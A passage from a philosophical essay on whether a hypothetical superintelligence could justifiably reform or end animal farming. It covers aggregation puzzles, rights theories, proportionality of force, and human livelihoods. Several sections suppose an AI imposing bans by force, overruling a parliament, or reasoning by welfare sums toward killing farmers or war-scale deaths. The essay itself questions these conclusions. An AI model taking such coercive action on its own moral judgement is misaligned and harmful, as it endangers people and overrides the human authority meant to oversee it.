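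Nozick didn't endorse the position, and his objections to it are strong. Taken literally, it might forbid punishing anyone for cruelty to animals, since a fine or a prison sentence harms a person for an animal's sake. He also asks whether we may cause slight discomfort to a person who has done animals no harm in order to save 10,000 of them from excruciating suffering. Most people would say we may. Many also think the rule against harming people has exceptions when enough other people would suffer terribly, and Nozick suggests that animal suffering might justify exceptions too, though less easily. He doesn't say how many animals it would take. If some number is enough, the position doesn't protect farmers beyond that number, and there may well be more animals than that on farms. Farmers are also less protected than the person in his example, because they do cause the suffering.

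The position's utilitarian treatment of animals also has problems. If people always gained much more from using an animal than the animal lost, it would allow us to sacrifice almost every animal. It would also seem to allow painless killing whenever an equally happy animal replaced the one killed. Nozick concluded that utilitarianism is incomplete even for animals.

### Where limited aggregation gives inconsistent answers

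Limited aggregation seems to fit most people's judgments about simple cases, but in mixed cases it can imply that adding a dying person to a group makes the group less worth saving. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew who can rescue either 100 people facing a mild impairment or 10 facing a severe one. Ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, so on this view the crew should head for the 100. On the way, they learn that someone in that group is dying. Mild impairments are irrelevant when compared with a death, and the 10 severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the crew should now turn around and save the 10.

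The adviser could avoid this by comparing each claim only with the strongest claim on the opposite side. Tomlin shows that this has an equally odd result. Suppose 10 people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one dying person. If one person with a mild impairment joins the dying person's side and a billion such people join the other, the one counts because the strongest opposing claim is a severe impairment, but the billion don't because the strongest claim against them is a death. So the dying person's side can now win.

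Joe Horton gives a related objection in *Always Aggregate* (2018), which Hart illustrates with hospital wards. Suppose that four lost limbs are as bad as one death, and that lost fingers count against paraplegia but not against death. A hospital director then faces these choices:

| One group | Other group | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person dying | 5 losing a limb | The 5 losing a limb |
| 100 facing paraplegia | 1,000 losing a finger | The 1,000 losing a finger |
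| 1 person dying | 1,000 losing a finger | The person dying |
| 100 facing paraplegia | 5 losing a limb | The 100 facing paraplegia |

Now the hospital merges the wards into two. One holds the dying person and the 100 facing paraplegia, and the other holds everyone losing limbs or fingers. The director should save the second ward according to the first two rows, and the first ward according to the last two, because in each case that ward's patients take priority in both comparisons. The patients and their illnesses are the same throughout, so the answer depends on how the director pairs the groups.

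Hart accepts that every version of limited aggregation has this result but doesn't think it is fatal. We can't always predict how a combination will do from how its parts do. A football team whose players are each worse than their counterparts can still win if they play well together. He would save the ward with the dying person, because the alternative is a rule under which adding more and stronger claims to a group can make it lose. Mann's *The relevance view* also defends the approach against Tomlin. Horton has a separate argument about risk and repeated decisions. Wu (2021) replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the problem is with the principles about choosing over time that Horton's argument relies on.

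But football teammates affect one another, and it is harder to see how strangers in a ward do. A superintelligence would also face this problem constantly, because it could decide farm by farm, country by country or all at once, and limited aggregation might give it a different answer each time. It would have great power over the result by choosing how to group its decisions. Full aggregation avoids the problem but could let 620 hens outweigh a child. Refusing to aggregate also avoids it, but one child could then outweigh any number of hens, even if feeding that child required keeping every cage farm open.

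None of these puzzles supports the diner's case, because they arise only when many weaker claims add up against a stronger one. Over a year of eating, the hen's claim is stronger than the diner's unless her moral weight is below about a sixth of a person's.

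## Whether to reform animal farming or abolish it

Even if a hen's interests outweigh a diner's, an AI that acted on this would still have to decide whether to ban cages, indoor sheds or egg farming altogether. Campaigners for hens disagree about which to ban, and most favour one of these three.

The mildest target is a minimum welfare standard, which would ban cages and fast-growing breeds and require effective stunning before slaughter. Campaigners already ask companies for similar standards. Open Philanthropy's *Broiler Chicken Welfare* describes two sets for meat chickens, the Better Chicken Commitment and the European Chicken Commitment, which cover breeds and housing. The second target is an end to factory farming, which would close all indoor, high-density farms. The third is an end to all use of animals for food, which would also close hill farms and backyard coops and presumably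 stop fishing.

The second target is the hardest to define. A barn with 20,000 slower-growing chickens and no cages could meet the welfare floor and still be a factory farm. Salmon in sea cages and shrimp in outdoor ponds are not kept indoors, so an enforcer that took the definition literally would close the chicken sheds but miss most of the 450 billion farmed fish and shrimp unless it named those farms separately.

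How much ending factory farming differs from ending all animal farming depends on the country. In the United States, according to *Meat Eating Discussions Should Basically Only Be About Factory Farming*, about 99 per cent of farmed animals are on factory farms, so the two goals are nearly the same. Worldwide, the share for land animals is about 74 per cent. Some people want to end only factory farming. Boeree (2025), in *Factory Farming is a Blight*, argues for phasing out industrial farming but writes warmly of a country childhood among people who cared for the animals they ate. On Our Hen House's podcast *The Hen Report* (2026), the hosts discuss the worry that campaigns against factory farming often stop short of asking people to eat fewer animals.

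### What each theory would forbid

Welfarism is the view that using animals can be acceptable if people treat them well enough. *Animals, Property, and Personhood* traces it to the nineteenth century, when people stopped regarding animals as mere things but still denied that they have a morally significant interest in staying alive. Most later theories are about whether that denial was right.

Singer is a utilitarian, so he objects to factory farming because of its effects on everyone's interests. In *Animal Liberation* he treats the objections to free-range eggs as relatively minor, though he notes that hatcheries still kill the male chicks and farmers kill hens that no longer lay enough. He has no objection in principle to cultivated meat, which is grown from cells.

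Tom Regan rejected this kind of sum. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) he argued that any "subject-of-a-life", a being with desires, memories and a welfare of its own, has inherent value, and that nobody may treat it as a resource for others. His argument mainly concerned mammals at least a year old, but he thought caution was reasonable with other animals. His view requires an end to commercial animal farming, even if farmers treat their animals kindly. But he would throw a dog off a sinking lifeboat before a human, because death harms the human more, and he would do the same with a million dogs.

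Gary Francione, a legal scholar, starts from the fact that animals are legally property. On their website, The Abolitionist Approach, he and Anna Charlton argue that every sentient being, however intelligent, has one basic right, which is not to be someone's property. They compare animal farming to slavery, which treating slaves better could not have made acceptable, and conclude that it is wrong to eat, wear or use animals at all. Francione would have people care for existing domesticated animals but stop breeding more.

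Robert Garner, a political theorist, debated Francione in their joint book *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010). He thinks animals have a right not to suffer at human hands, but that using them isn't always wrong. In later work he presents this position as a goal for the world as it is. His ideal is a more demanding position that gives weight to an animal's interest in staying alive.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka agree with Francione that slaughter should end, but not that domesticated animals should be allowed to die out. In *Zoopolis* (2011) they point out that the remedy for slavery was to make freed people citizens. They would make domesticated animals citizens too, with a right to a home, medical care and a say in how they live, expressed through people who know them well. Wild animals would have sovereignty over their own territory. Citizens contribute to their communities, so people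 could eat a hen's eggs if she lived well and nobody killed her when she stopped laying. Donaldson and Kymlicka are wary of selling the eggs, because profit would push owners towards exploitation.

| | Eggs from well-kept hens | Cultivated meat | Animals engineered not to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Yes, if the hens live well | Yes | Yes |
| Regan | Not from a commercial farm | Yes, if nobody uses animals to make it | No, if they are still subjects-of-a-life |
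| Francione | No | Only if nobody uses animals to make it | No, if they are still sentient |
| Garner (present goal) | Yes, if the hens don't suffer | Yes | Yes |
| Donaldson and Kymlicka | Yes, from hens who live as citizens | Probably | No, if people breed them for slaughter |

The entries for cultivated meat and engineered animals mostly apply each theory's principles to cases its author said little about. Cultivated meat does best, but there isn't much of it. Species Unite's *UPSIDE Foods launches commercial-scale cultivated chicken* reports that one company can now make more than a million pounds of it a year, at about the price of premium organic chicken. That would replace roughly 270,000 of the more than 73 billion chickens that people kill each year.

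### Where a counter of suffering would stop

Suppose the AI only adds up welfare, as in the earlier sum. Switching to slower-growing breeds would cut a meat chicken's lifetime pain by about 35 per cent. Moving a hen from a cage to a barn where she can nest and forage would cut her pain by about 55 per cent, if the barn added no new harms. If these cuts held across factory farms, a welfare floor would reduce the harm at the median weight from 382 million units to between 170 and 250 million. That is still more than twice the 80 million units that people gain, so the AI would have reason to go further.

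The superintelligence might have no reason to go as far as Francione, however. If farmed animals did not suffer in life or at death, an AI that cared only about suffering would have no objection to farming them. If it cared about pleasure too, and thought good farmed lives were a benefit, it might want more of them.

The theories disagree most sharply about hens bred to enjoy living in cages. Singer's principles give little reason to object if the hens really are happy. Regan and Francione would object as much as ever, just as an opponent of slavery would still object if the slaves had been bred to like it. But if engineers grew chicken bodies without brains, the rights theorists would probably not object either, because there would be nobody to wrong. The Anima International writer leans towards counting wellbeing but allows that autonomy or something else might matter more, in which case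 an AI fixed on wellbeing could waste an astronomical amount of value.

Painless farming may also be impossible in a competitive market. Sam Tucker-Davis, an animal advocate, defines factory farming as farming that aims for the most output at the least cost, and denies that such farms could give animals good lives. Asimov Press' *Before They Hatch* similarly argues that competition removes most comforts that don't pay for themselves, but concludes that people should invent comforts that do.

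An AI with power over farms could forbid the cheaper and crueller methods, but it would have to monitor the animals' welfare in every shed indefinitely. According to Species Unite's *AI robots will be in charge of animal welfare*, robots already monitor millions of pigs at China's biggest pork producer, but an advocate who saw the system found that it tracks health, not welfare. I suspect policing painless farms forever could involve more coercion than closing them once.

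### Francione's rejection of violence

Francione makes the most demanding claim on behalf of animals, but he rules out violence to enforce it. He and Charlton give three reasons. They see animal rights as an extension of the peace movement. They find no principled way to single out some exploiters as fair targets, since most people take part in exploiting animals. They also argue that the public could only see violence against this exploitation as pathological, because exploiting animals seems normal to nearly everyone.

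The third reason is about persuasion, and a superintelligence that didn't need public support could ignore it. The second is harder to dismiss, because if raising a chicken made someone a legitimate target, paying for the chicken might too, and the argument would then justify violence against most of humanity. One could argue for singling out farmers because they do more of the harm than shoppers, or because stopping them would be most useful, but both are weaker grounds for hurting people than guilt.

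Francione and Charlton's position on milder degrees of force is less clear. They recommend going vegan and teaching others to, and their principles don't mention taxes or compulsory purchase. A vegan majority could presumably ban animal farming without giving up nonviolence as Francione and Charlton understand it, though police would still have to enforce the ban.

### Do reforms lead to abolition or entrench farming?

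Francione and Charlton tell supporters not to campaign for welfare reform. They also reject single-issue campaigns, such as those against fur, because attacking one use of animals as especially bad implies that the others are acceptable. They think such campaigns promote exploitation and make advocates partners of the industry. Alistair Currie, commenting on *EA Should Invest in Animal Liberation and Diet Change Advocacy*, makes a related complaint that the influence of effective altruists has left the animal liberation movement scared to say its own name.

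There is some evidence that welfare schemes reassure people more than they should. In a 2021 survey by the advocacy group Farm Forward, 39 per cent of respondents wrongly thought that one scheme's labels meant the animals had consistent access to the outdoors. The survey didn't show that these people ate more meat as a result.

Beyond Cage Free (2026), an open letter to effective altruists and the AI industry, asks donors to move money from welfare reforms to plant-based food. It argues that cage-free farms need more hens to produce the same number of eggs. It also cites a paper by the campaign group PETA that concludes cage-free hens are only marginally better off, no better off or in some respects worse off, with more infections, pecking and broken bones.

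These harms are real, but the letter also grants that cage-free hens can forage and build nests. Being unable to do so causes caged hens the most suffering. If leaving the cage cuts a hen's pain by 55 per cent, farmers would have to keep more than twice as many hens for total pain to stay the same. For the letter to be right about suffering, the new harms would have to be far worse than the Welfare Footprint Institute estimates.

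Defenders of reform point to what it has achieved. Cant (2026), in *How Corporate Campaigns Advanced Farmed Animal Welfare*, summarises research on how campaigns against particular companies became one of the animal welfare movement's most powerful tools. Nalon and Hameleers (2026), in *Investing In Power*, argue that lasting change depends on binding law and political strategy, and that public sympathy isn't enough. In a reply on *Announcing Innovate Animal Ag*, a defender of welfare technology argues that campaigns against the worst practices largely avoid pushing people towards eating smaller animals, which campaigns against meat in general might do.

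Reform can also shrink an industry. After California began requiring more space for hens in 2015, the economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that the state soon had about a third fewer hens than it would otherwise have had, and that shoppers paid more for eggs. This is evidence against the idea that reform always makes farming more profitable, though it is little help in judging whether reform leads to abolition. No country has abolished animal farming by either route.

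### The 2026 quarrel over welfare technology

An argument broke out in 2026 over "welfare tech", meaning technology that improves animals' lives and, according to its keenest supporters, pays for itself. Much of the argument arises because a cage ban raises farmers' costs, while a machine they want to buy may lower them.

Growing funding has made the argument urgent. *Factory Farming 2.0* (Collectively Gary, 2026), a newsletter essay from a group Tucker-Davis founded, reports that one animal welfare fund plans to give out over $20 million a year, up from about $6 million in 2025, and that some donors have grown rich on shares in AI companies. Its main example is Frontier Husbandry, a nonprofit that is hiring staff to run a commercial chicken farm and will sell its birds for slaughter. Donors would pay for experiments that no ordinary farmer would risk. The essay proposes judging donations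 by a "durability test" of whether a project makes the industries that exploit animals more or less durable, regardless of whether it reduces suffering inside them.

Eitan defends reform in *Announcing Spring*. He co-founded Spring Innovation Fund, a nonprofit that starts and backs welfare tech companies. His best example is in-ovo sexing, which identifies male embryos before they hatch. Hatcheries kill about 7 billion male chicks a year, and he argues that Germany and France could ban the practice because hatcheries had a way to comply. Innovate Animal Ag, a group that promotes in-ovo sexing, also advertises that the technology could make the industry more efficient, which is what worries the critics.

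Eitan accepts that cheaper production can mean more animals. He replies that an electric stunner adds a tiny fraction of a cent to the cost of each shrimp, so it barely affects how many shrimp farms raise, and that preventing deaths on the farm means breeding fewer animals for the same amount of meat. Both points are reasonable. If a device cuts each animal's pain by a third, farms would have to raise 50 per cent more animals to cancel the gain. If it cuts pain by 2 per cent, an increase of about 2 per cent would be enough. Growth in animal numbers is therefore most likely to outweigh the benefit when a product saves farmers a lot of money and helps animals a little, as may be true of some monitoring systems. Payne (2026), in *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms*, reports critics' fears that technology for detecting pain will do more to sustain factory farming than to improve it.

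The durability test has the opposite weakness, since it does not measure suffering. A chicken disease that bankrupted farmers would pass the test, while a painkiller for chickens that slightly raised farmers' profits would fail it. The test makes sense as one consideration among several.

Rockwell and Billington (2026), in *Beware Silver Bullets*, are less hostile to shrimp stunning but fear that the enthusiasm for it will end in disappointment. Advocates were once just as excited about handing out leaflets and about cultivated meat, and were then disappointed, and shrimp stunning may be following the same pattern. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps farms adopt stunners, conceded in its reply to *Animal welfare has an evidence problem* that peer-reviewed evidence on them is limited, though it says it also has unpublished evidence. An enforcer that required "effective stunning" for shrimp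 would first have to find out what works.

The dispute is about what people with limited power should do next. A superintelligence able to close any farm wouldn't need reforms as steps toward abolition, and it could close a more profitable industry just as easily. It might still care whether reforms entrenched the industry if it meant to hand control back to people afterwards.

### Animals helped and people burdened

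| Target | Animals covered | Harm removed, out of 382 million units | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare floor | Up to 16 billion meat chickens and laying hens, plus other animals at slaughter | About 135 to 210 million | Farmers who refit barns, and shoppers who pay more |
| End to factory farming | About 23 billion land animals | All of it | Factory farm owners and workers, and most people who eat meat in rich countries |
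| End to all use for food | About 31 billion land animals, and all fish and shrimp | All of it, plus or minus the value of the other lives | All of these, and herders, smallholders and fishers |

Going from the second target to the third adds about 8 billion land animals. Some of them suffer badly, but others may have lives worth living, and some of the world's poorest people depend on these animals. An AI that counted suffering would probably do better to extend the second target to fish and shrimp farms instead. By the earlier estimate, closing those would remove over three times as much harm as closing every factory farm on land. The case for closing the hill farms as well rests mainly on animals' rights, and Francione, its strictest proponent, would not use violence to close them.

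## When force against farmers and eaters would be proportionate

If police officers hear a dog screaming, they may break down the door and pull the owner off the dog, and hardly anyone would say they had wronged him. *In Defense of Direct Action* (Hardman, 2021) starts from a similar case invented by Norcross. Fred can taste chocolate only with a hormone that puppies produce in extreme pain, so he cages 26 puppies in his basement and mutilates them without anaesthetic. The police arrest him, and his love of chocolate is no defence.

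Hardman then varies the case. In one version a neighbour, Jim, breaks in, ties Fred to a beam and calls the police. In another, Jim threatens Fred with a gun. In a third, the police can't act because Fred has exploited a legal loophole for medical research, so Jim waits until Fred is out, takes the puppies, wrecks the equipment and floods the basement with sewage. Hardman expects most readers to find all of this permissible unless there is some overriding reason against it, and sees no relevant difference between a puppy and a pig.

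### From Fred to a farm

Unlike Fred's basement, farming is lawful, most people take part in it, and it feeds them.

The law matters less than it seems to, because the loophole stops the officers from intervening without reducing the puppies' suffering. But the law does affect what people can fairly expect. A farmer who borrowed money to build a barn that met every regulation has a claim to compensation that a dog torturer lacks.

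Taking part in something nearly everyone does can excuse a person without making the act right. Hereth (2019), in *The Resurrection of Radical Pacifism*, discusses an ancient Hittite lord who owns slaves in a society where nobody questions slavery. Perhaps he isn't to blame, but his slaves may still fight back if defensive force is ever permissible. Hereth also quotes the philosopher John Hadley, who notes that letting ignorance protect people from force would have the odd result that teaching them about animal rights would be wrong, because they would lose their protection by learning. An excuse is still a good reason to use the gentlest force that works and not to punish farmers for what they did before the law changed.

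Proportionality depends most on whether people need animals for food. "Humane Intervention" (Cochrane and Cooke 2016) borrows an example of a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. The owner normally has a right to keep people out, but the hiker's need overrides it. A herder whose children would go hungry without the family's goats is in much the same position. A shopper choosing between chicken and lentils is closer to Fred.

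### Conditions for defending a third party

Most accounts of when someone may use force to protect another person include these conditions:

1. Someone is wrongly harming the victim or is about to.
2. No less harmful means would stop it.
3. The force has a reasonable chance of success.
4. The force falls on the people responsible.
5. The harm it does is not excessive for the harm it prevents.

The harm on a factory farm is certainly in progress. But in *Animal rights and environmental terrorism*, Steve Cooke distinguishes urgent threats from lasting ones. A bystander may step in at once to stop a man kicking a dog. Where a threat isn't urgent, the rules of war are a better guide than those of self-defence, and they raise the question of who has the authority to judge. A factory farm is both kinds of threat. A hen with a broken breastbone is in pain now, but the industry is decades old, and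 there is time to try laws and arguments first.

The need for a reasonable chance of success counts heavily against violence by activists today. Müller and Spang's *If animals have rights, why not bomb slaughterhouses?* describes a British campaign that attacked and threatened an animal-testing company in the 1990s and 2000s. Scotland Yard set up a new department to watch activists, the United States passed a law that treated them as terrorists, and the movement ended up weaker. Müller and Spang think violence against a mature industry will usually backfire. Garmendia da Trindade's *Three Objections to the Use of Violence in Defence of Nonhuman Animals* replies that this argument is not decisive, and Hardman thinks practical reasons rule out most but not all direct action.

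A superintelligence could overpower any backlash. Müller and Spang consider a similar case, an army able to besiege the whole American meat industry, and admit that their argument that violence would backfire doesn't apply to it. But they argue that such a powerful agent could have brought about change peacefully, so its violence would be unnecessary. The main obstacle to justifying force is therefore necessity, which depends on whether people would accept the peaceful alternatives.

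### Who is responsible

Cooke would limit the most severe force to people directly involved in animal agriculture, such as farmers and slaughterhouse workers, and exclude those who only vote for the system or enjoy its products. This partly answers Francione's worry that violence against exploiters would have no principled limit.

Taking part directly is a rough guide to responsibility, however. Many American chicken farmers work under contract for a company that owns the birds and chooses the breed. A farmer may be deep in debt and unable to switch to a slower-growing breed, while the company's directors could order the switch. Slaughterhouse workers have even less control, and many have few other jobs open to them. If responsibility depends on what someone could have done differently, company owners and directors should bear most of the burden, even if they never handle a bird.

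Consumers have plenty of choice about what they eat, but each one has little effect on animal suffering. Singer and others argue that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong because it contributes to the suffering. Russ Shafer-Landau replies that if the suffering doesn't depend on your purchase, you have no duty to avoid buying the meat.

The usual answer uses expected effects. Suppose a supermarket orders chickens in crates of 25. Twenty-four sales out of 25 change nothing, and the other triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know which sale is hers has a 1-in-25 chance of adding 25 chickens, so on average she adds one chicken and its 50 hours of disabling pain. In practice, when one person gives up chicken, the price falls slightly and other people eat a little more. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimate that giving up a pound of chicken reduces production by about 0.76 pounds,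 which lowers the expected effect to about 38 hours.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that the average effect of purchases can be a bad guide to the effect of a single one. Shops throw away unsold meat, wholesalers hold stock, and farms plan their output in advance, so the supply chain absorbs many small changes. The chance that one purchase triggers an extra order could therefore be far below 1 in 25. If it were 1 in 1,000, buying a chicken would add 0.025 birds on average, or about 75 minutes of disabling pain.

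Budolfson is right that a shopper with specific evidence of slack, such as a shop that always throws chickens away, may have almost no effect. But slack can't absorb a large and lasting drop in demand. If a million people each gave up a chicken every month, farms would eventually raise about 760,000 fewer birds a month, on Norwood and Lusk's estimate. If most purchases make no difference, a few must make a large one, and a shopper who can't tell which kind hers is should probably assume the average effect. *Animals and Causal Impotence* (Hereth 2016) argues that buying the products of an abhorrent practice can be wrong even without any causal effect.

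Even an average consumer is responsible for very little of the harm. At the median weight, the factory-farmed animals kept for each person suffer about 0.05 units of harm a year on the earlier scale. A farm with 37,500 chickens causes about 620 units a year, roughly 13,000 times as much. Taxing the chicken a shopper buys may be proportionate, but jailing her would not be. Closing the farm would also make any force against her unnecessary.

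### Whether killing could be proportionate

Based on the same figures, closing the farm against its owner's will seems proportionate. The farm's share of the benefit to eaters is about 130 units a year, compared with the 620 units of harm. If ten people lose their livelihoods, at the 0.5 units each assumed earlier, that adds a one-off loss of 5 units.

By this arithmetic, killing the farmer would also be worthwhile if nothing else would close the farm. A farmer who loses thirty years of life at 0.2 above neutral loses only 6 units of welfare. Most people would think this killing monstrous. If they are right, proportionality involves more than adding up welfare.

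Hereth examines the problem through the case of Nour, a 17-year-old who works the night shift at a zoo and must kill some healthy pigs to save money. Activists can save them only by slitting her throat. If pigs have rights about as strong as ours, Nour resembles a guard at a prison where innocent people are about to die, and killing her seems permissible. Hereth calls this the Militancy Objection to animal rights. Hadley (2009), in *Animal rights and self-defense theory*, explains why anyone who gives animals equal status will find the objection hard to escape. On that view, most people who harm animals are culpable attackers, and their victims threaten nobody.

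Hereth considers several ways to defend the intuition that killing Nour would be wrong. McMahan and others hold that a pig loses less by dying than a person does. But that shows only that killing a person to save one pig is disproportionate, and Nour is about to kill several. It also doesn't explain the intuition, because killing Nour would seem no better if she had a week to live and the pigs had decades. Condemning vigilantes doesn't help either, because a rule against them would not forbid Canada from freeing all its own animals and then invading the United States to free the rest.

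This leaves militancy and pacifism, which Hereth considers equally hard to believe because militancy permits killing Nour and pacifism forbids violence even against a murderer. Hereth favours pacifism. Everyone agrees that Nour had a right not to be killed before she threatened the pigs, and when we can't tell whether people have lost such a right, we should assume they still have it. Killing someone is also harder to justify than failing to save someone.

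Both arguments depend on the tie, which is doubtful. Most people are far surer that a woman may fight off a rapist than of any theory about pigs. On a middle position, animals' claims are strong enough to justify restraining people and taking their property, but not killing anyone. This fits the judgments that you may drag a man away from a dog but may not cut Nour's throat. Like limited aggregation, though, it requires a cutoff that nobody has specified exactly.

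Pacifism might also rule out too much. Hereth leaves open whether it would forbid arrest and imprisonment. If it does, no government could fully enforce a ban on cages or send officers to rescue the dog.

### Force between states

Cochrane and Cooke ask whether one state could justifiably invade another to protect animals, which they call "humane intervention". They apply the usual tests for a just war and conclude that such an invasion could be right in principle but that none could be right today.

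Cochrane and Cooke think animals' basic rights give outsiders a just cause for intervening in every country. Proportionality is harder to satisfy, in their view, because most people have a stronger right to life than most animals, since people have plans and stronger ties to their own futures. But that right isn't absolute. If shutting down industrial slaughter endangered only a small number of people, they would call it proportionate.

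The present obstacle to using force is a lack of authority. No international body has the job of protecting animals, and any state that invaded another to protect them would be a hypocrite, because every state violates animals' rights on a vast scale. A superintelligence might own no farms and so escape the charge of hypocrisy, but that would not give it the authority to use force.

Sabotage and rescue by individuals raise smaller versions of these issues. Hadley argues in *Animal rights extremism and the terrorism question* (2009) that most documented cases aren't terrorism. Cooke agrees, arguing that people who take animals from a laboratory are usually trying to prevent harm, not to frighten the public. In *On the Duty of Animal Liberation*, Cooke goes further and argues that duties to rescue and defend animals can require people to break the law and, in limited circumstances, even to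 harm other people.

### Taste, habit, religion, income and subsistence

A measure that is proportionate when it deprives people of bacon they enjoy may be indefensible when it deprives them of their only source of protein. The table gives a judgement for each degree of force, assuming that the force targets factory farming, that a chicken's moral weight is near the median and that every milder degree has failed.

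| Interest | Tax | Ban with penalties | Compulsory purchase or seizure | Physical force against resisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Yes | Yes, on producers and sellers | Yes | Restraint only |
| Habit | Yes | Yes, with notice | Yes, with notice | Restraint only |
| Religion | Yes | Yes, if believers can still get meat for their rites | Yes, on the same condition | Restraint only, and never at a rite |
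| Income | Yes | Yes, with help to change work | Yes, with payment | Arrest, but not killing |
| Subsistence | No | No | Only if replacement food comes first | No |

Taste is the weakest of these interests, since the hen's claim is already stronger than the diner's. Breaking habits means learning to cook and eat differently, but that difficulty is mostly temporary. Religion is more serious because a rite may have no substitute, but few rites require an animal from a factory farm. Many Muslims sacrifice a sheep or goat at Eid al-Adha, for instance. A ban on all use of animals would forbid that sacrifice, and the suffering of a well-kept sheep is a much weaker reason to do so than the suffering of a factory-farmed animal.

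For farmers, payment makes the greatest difference. Farmers who are paid would be forced to change jobs but not ruined, although no payment fully replaces a farm that a family has run for generations. For people who depend on their own animals, even a small tax could take food from children. The measured harm to these people could be large, and the case for using force against them is the weakest.

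Deckers (2016), in *Animal (De)liberation*, argues for a legal ban with similar exceptions. His "qualified moral veganism", as Paez (2017) summarises it in *The pitfalls of qualified moral veganism*, holds that most people have a duty to avoid animal products, but some circumstances justify eating them. According to Ebibliotekos' review *Abolition of Meat* (2019), Deckers thinks most societies where plant-based food is readily available should adopt vegan diets. One of his main reasons is that animal products damage human health, including the health of vegans, who suffer from the environmental damage too.

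The argument from harm to people avoids much of the dispute over how much hens feel. Even someone who thinks chickens don't matter has to justify a farm's pollution to the neighbours who breathe it. But harm to people may justify only as much force as it takes to reduce that harm, and cleaner barns or a pollution tax might be enough. A ban aimed mainly at climate damage would also risk shifting people from beef to chicken.

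### Deaths from enforcement

Nobody seems to have estimated how many people would be hurt in closing the world's farms, but ordinary policing gives a rough idea. Police in the United States make around 7 million arrests a year and kill about 1,100 people, or one for every 6,500 arrests. They injure perhaps 100,000, or one for every 70.

If the 23 billion animals on factory farms lived on farms of 37,500 each, there would be about 613,000 farms to close. If one closure in ten led to an arrest, there would be about nine deaths and 900 injuries at the American rates. Farmers losing everything might fight harder than ordinary suspects, and if their arrests were a hundred times as deadly, about 900 people would die. By the earlier calculation, closing every factory farm would produce a net gain of about 302 million units a year, while a death that takes away sixty good years would be a loss of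 12 units.

Under full aggregation, one year's gain from closure would outweigh about 25 million human deaths, which is more than most estimates of the death toll of the First World War. An AI that treated proportionality as a sum could start a war that deadly and believe it had acted with restraint. This is probably the best reason to want a limit on killing that doesn't depend on the sum.

A strict limit needn't rule out policing, because governments already enforce ordinary laws knowing that a few arrests will end in death. In the example with nine deaths, a farm owner faces a risk of about 1 in 65,000 and, unlike a bystander in a war, can nearly eliminate it by not resisting. The comparison with ordinary policing would be much weaker if all animal farming were ended, because enforcers would be set against herders defending their only food.

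### Imposing a contested morality

Many liberals think that a state wrongs its citizens when it coerces them on grounds they can reasonably reject, even if those grounds are correct. What happens to people matters, but they are also entitled to live by their own judgement. A superintelligence that closed farms because it understood hens better than the farmers did would treat those farmers like children.

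The standard reply is that the harm falls on others. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce people to prevent harm to others, but not for their own good. Fred also rejects the morality that the police impose on him, but few people would say this gives him a right to continue what he does in his basement. Slaveholders sincerely disagreed with abolitionists, but slaves had no duty to wait for slaveholders to change their minds.

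But people disagree about whether hens are among the "others" whose claims can justify force. Abortion raises the same difficulty. People who believe a fetus has a full right to life think abortion harms others, yet few of them think they may close clinics by force. Hereth cites Christopher Kaczor's explanation that private enforcement is likely to break down social order and cause worse injustices. Hadley thinks farming is importantly different, because a pregnant woman is responsible only through acts that weren't wrong in themselves, while on the egalitarian view a farmer wrongs the animals directly.

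The strength of the objection depends on what the ban forbids. Cruelty laws already impose Birch's principle against gratuitous suffering on people who reject it. A ban on cages applies the same principle to hens, and much of the dispute over it is about facts, such as how much a hen feels and how much better a barn would be. The objection is much stronger against a ban on eating eggs from a well-kept backyard flock, because that ban needs a theory of animal rights that most people reject.

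It also matters who enforces the ban. An AI that overruled a parliament's vote to keep cages would have to be right about the hens' suffering and right that no honest argument could have won the vote, and it would be the only judge of both.

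## What a sudden end to livestock farming would cost people

The calculations so far leave out the harm to people from the change itself, which depends mostly on who loses their animals. If every livestock farm closed tomorrow, a chicken company's shareholders would lose money, but a herder in northern Kenya could lose the family's food, income and savings.

### Who lives off livestock

Estimates of how many people depend on livestock range from more than one billion to 1.7 billion. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, 2026) gives the lowest figure, the World Bank's *Moving Towards Sustainability* (2021) gives almost 1.3 billion, and the International Livestock Research Institute's *Corporate report 2026* (ILRI, 2026) gives the highest. Baltenweck's *Employment and inclusive economic growth* explains that the highest figure includes hired workers and people who process and sell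 livestock products, and that data on livestock jobs in poorer countries are scanty.

*Fact Check 1* (Salmon, 2018) traced the figure of one billion to a 1999 calculation that 987 million poor smallholders depended on livestock. Later estimates of poor livestock keepers were lower, at 556 million and 766 million. The number most relevant to a sudden ban is smaller still, at about 330 million people with very little else to fall back on. According to *Sustainable livestock transformation* (2023), from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, 659 million people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2019, and about half of them depended directly on livestock.

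Pastoralists, who live mainly by herding animals on natural pasture, would find it hardest to change. IDEASS, a development programme, quotes an FAO figure of more than 200 million pastoralists in 100 countries. FAO's *rangelands and pastoralists are part of the answer* (2026) estimates that rangelands cover around half of the world's land, much of it too dry, cold or steep for crops. In the driest areas, herders may walk their animals more than 800 kilometres in a season to find grass. Where crops fail, people who can't herd usually have to leave.

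Smallholders who keep a few animals alongside their crops could still farm, but they would be poorer. According to Down To Earth's *Quick facts about the world's livestock economy*, in about 2010 such mixed farms supported almost 2 billion people, half of them poor, and the average Indian dairy herd had 3.3 cows and buffaloes.

Contract chicken growers could learn another trade, but they would still owe money on sheds that have few other uses. A few American growers have turned theirs into mushroom farms, but demand for mushrooms is limited. Slaughterhouse workers have no such investment to lose, and other food factories need people who can cut and pack. But a slaughterhouse is often the biggest employer in its town, and some of its workers are migrants whose visas depend on the job.

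Total farm work would shrink by less than livestock work. In *Labour requirements for healthy and sustainable diets*, Vittis, Obersteiner and colleagues (2025) combined estimates of the labour each food needs with a model of food production in 179 countries. They estimated that farms would need 22 to 28 per cent less labour if everyone ate a vegetarian or vegan diet in 2030. The University of Oxford's *Global shift towards plant-based diets could reshape farming jobs and reduce labour* (2025) puts the largest loss at 106 million full-time jobs, while growing fruit and vegetables would need 18 to 56 million more workers. In a quarter to half of countries, depending on the diet, farms would need more workers. Those jobs would be where fruit and vegetables grow, so they would do little to help herders in countries such as Mauritania.

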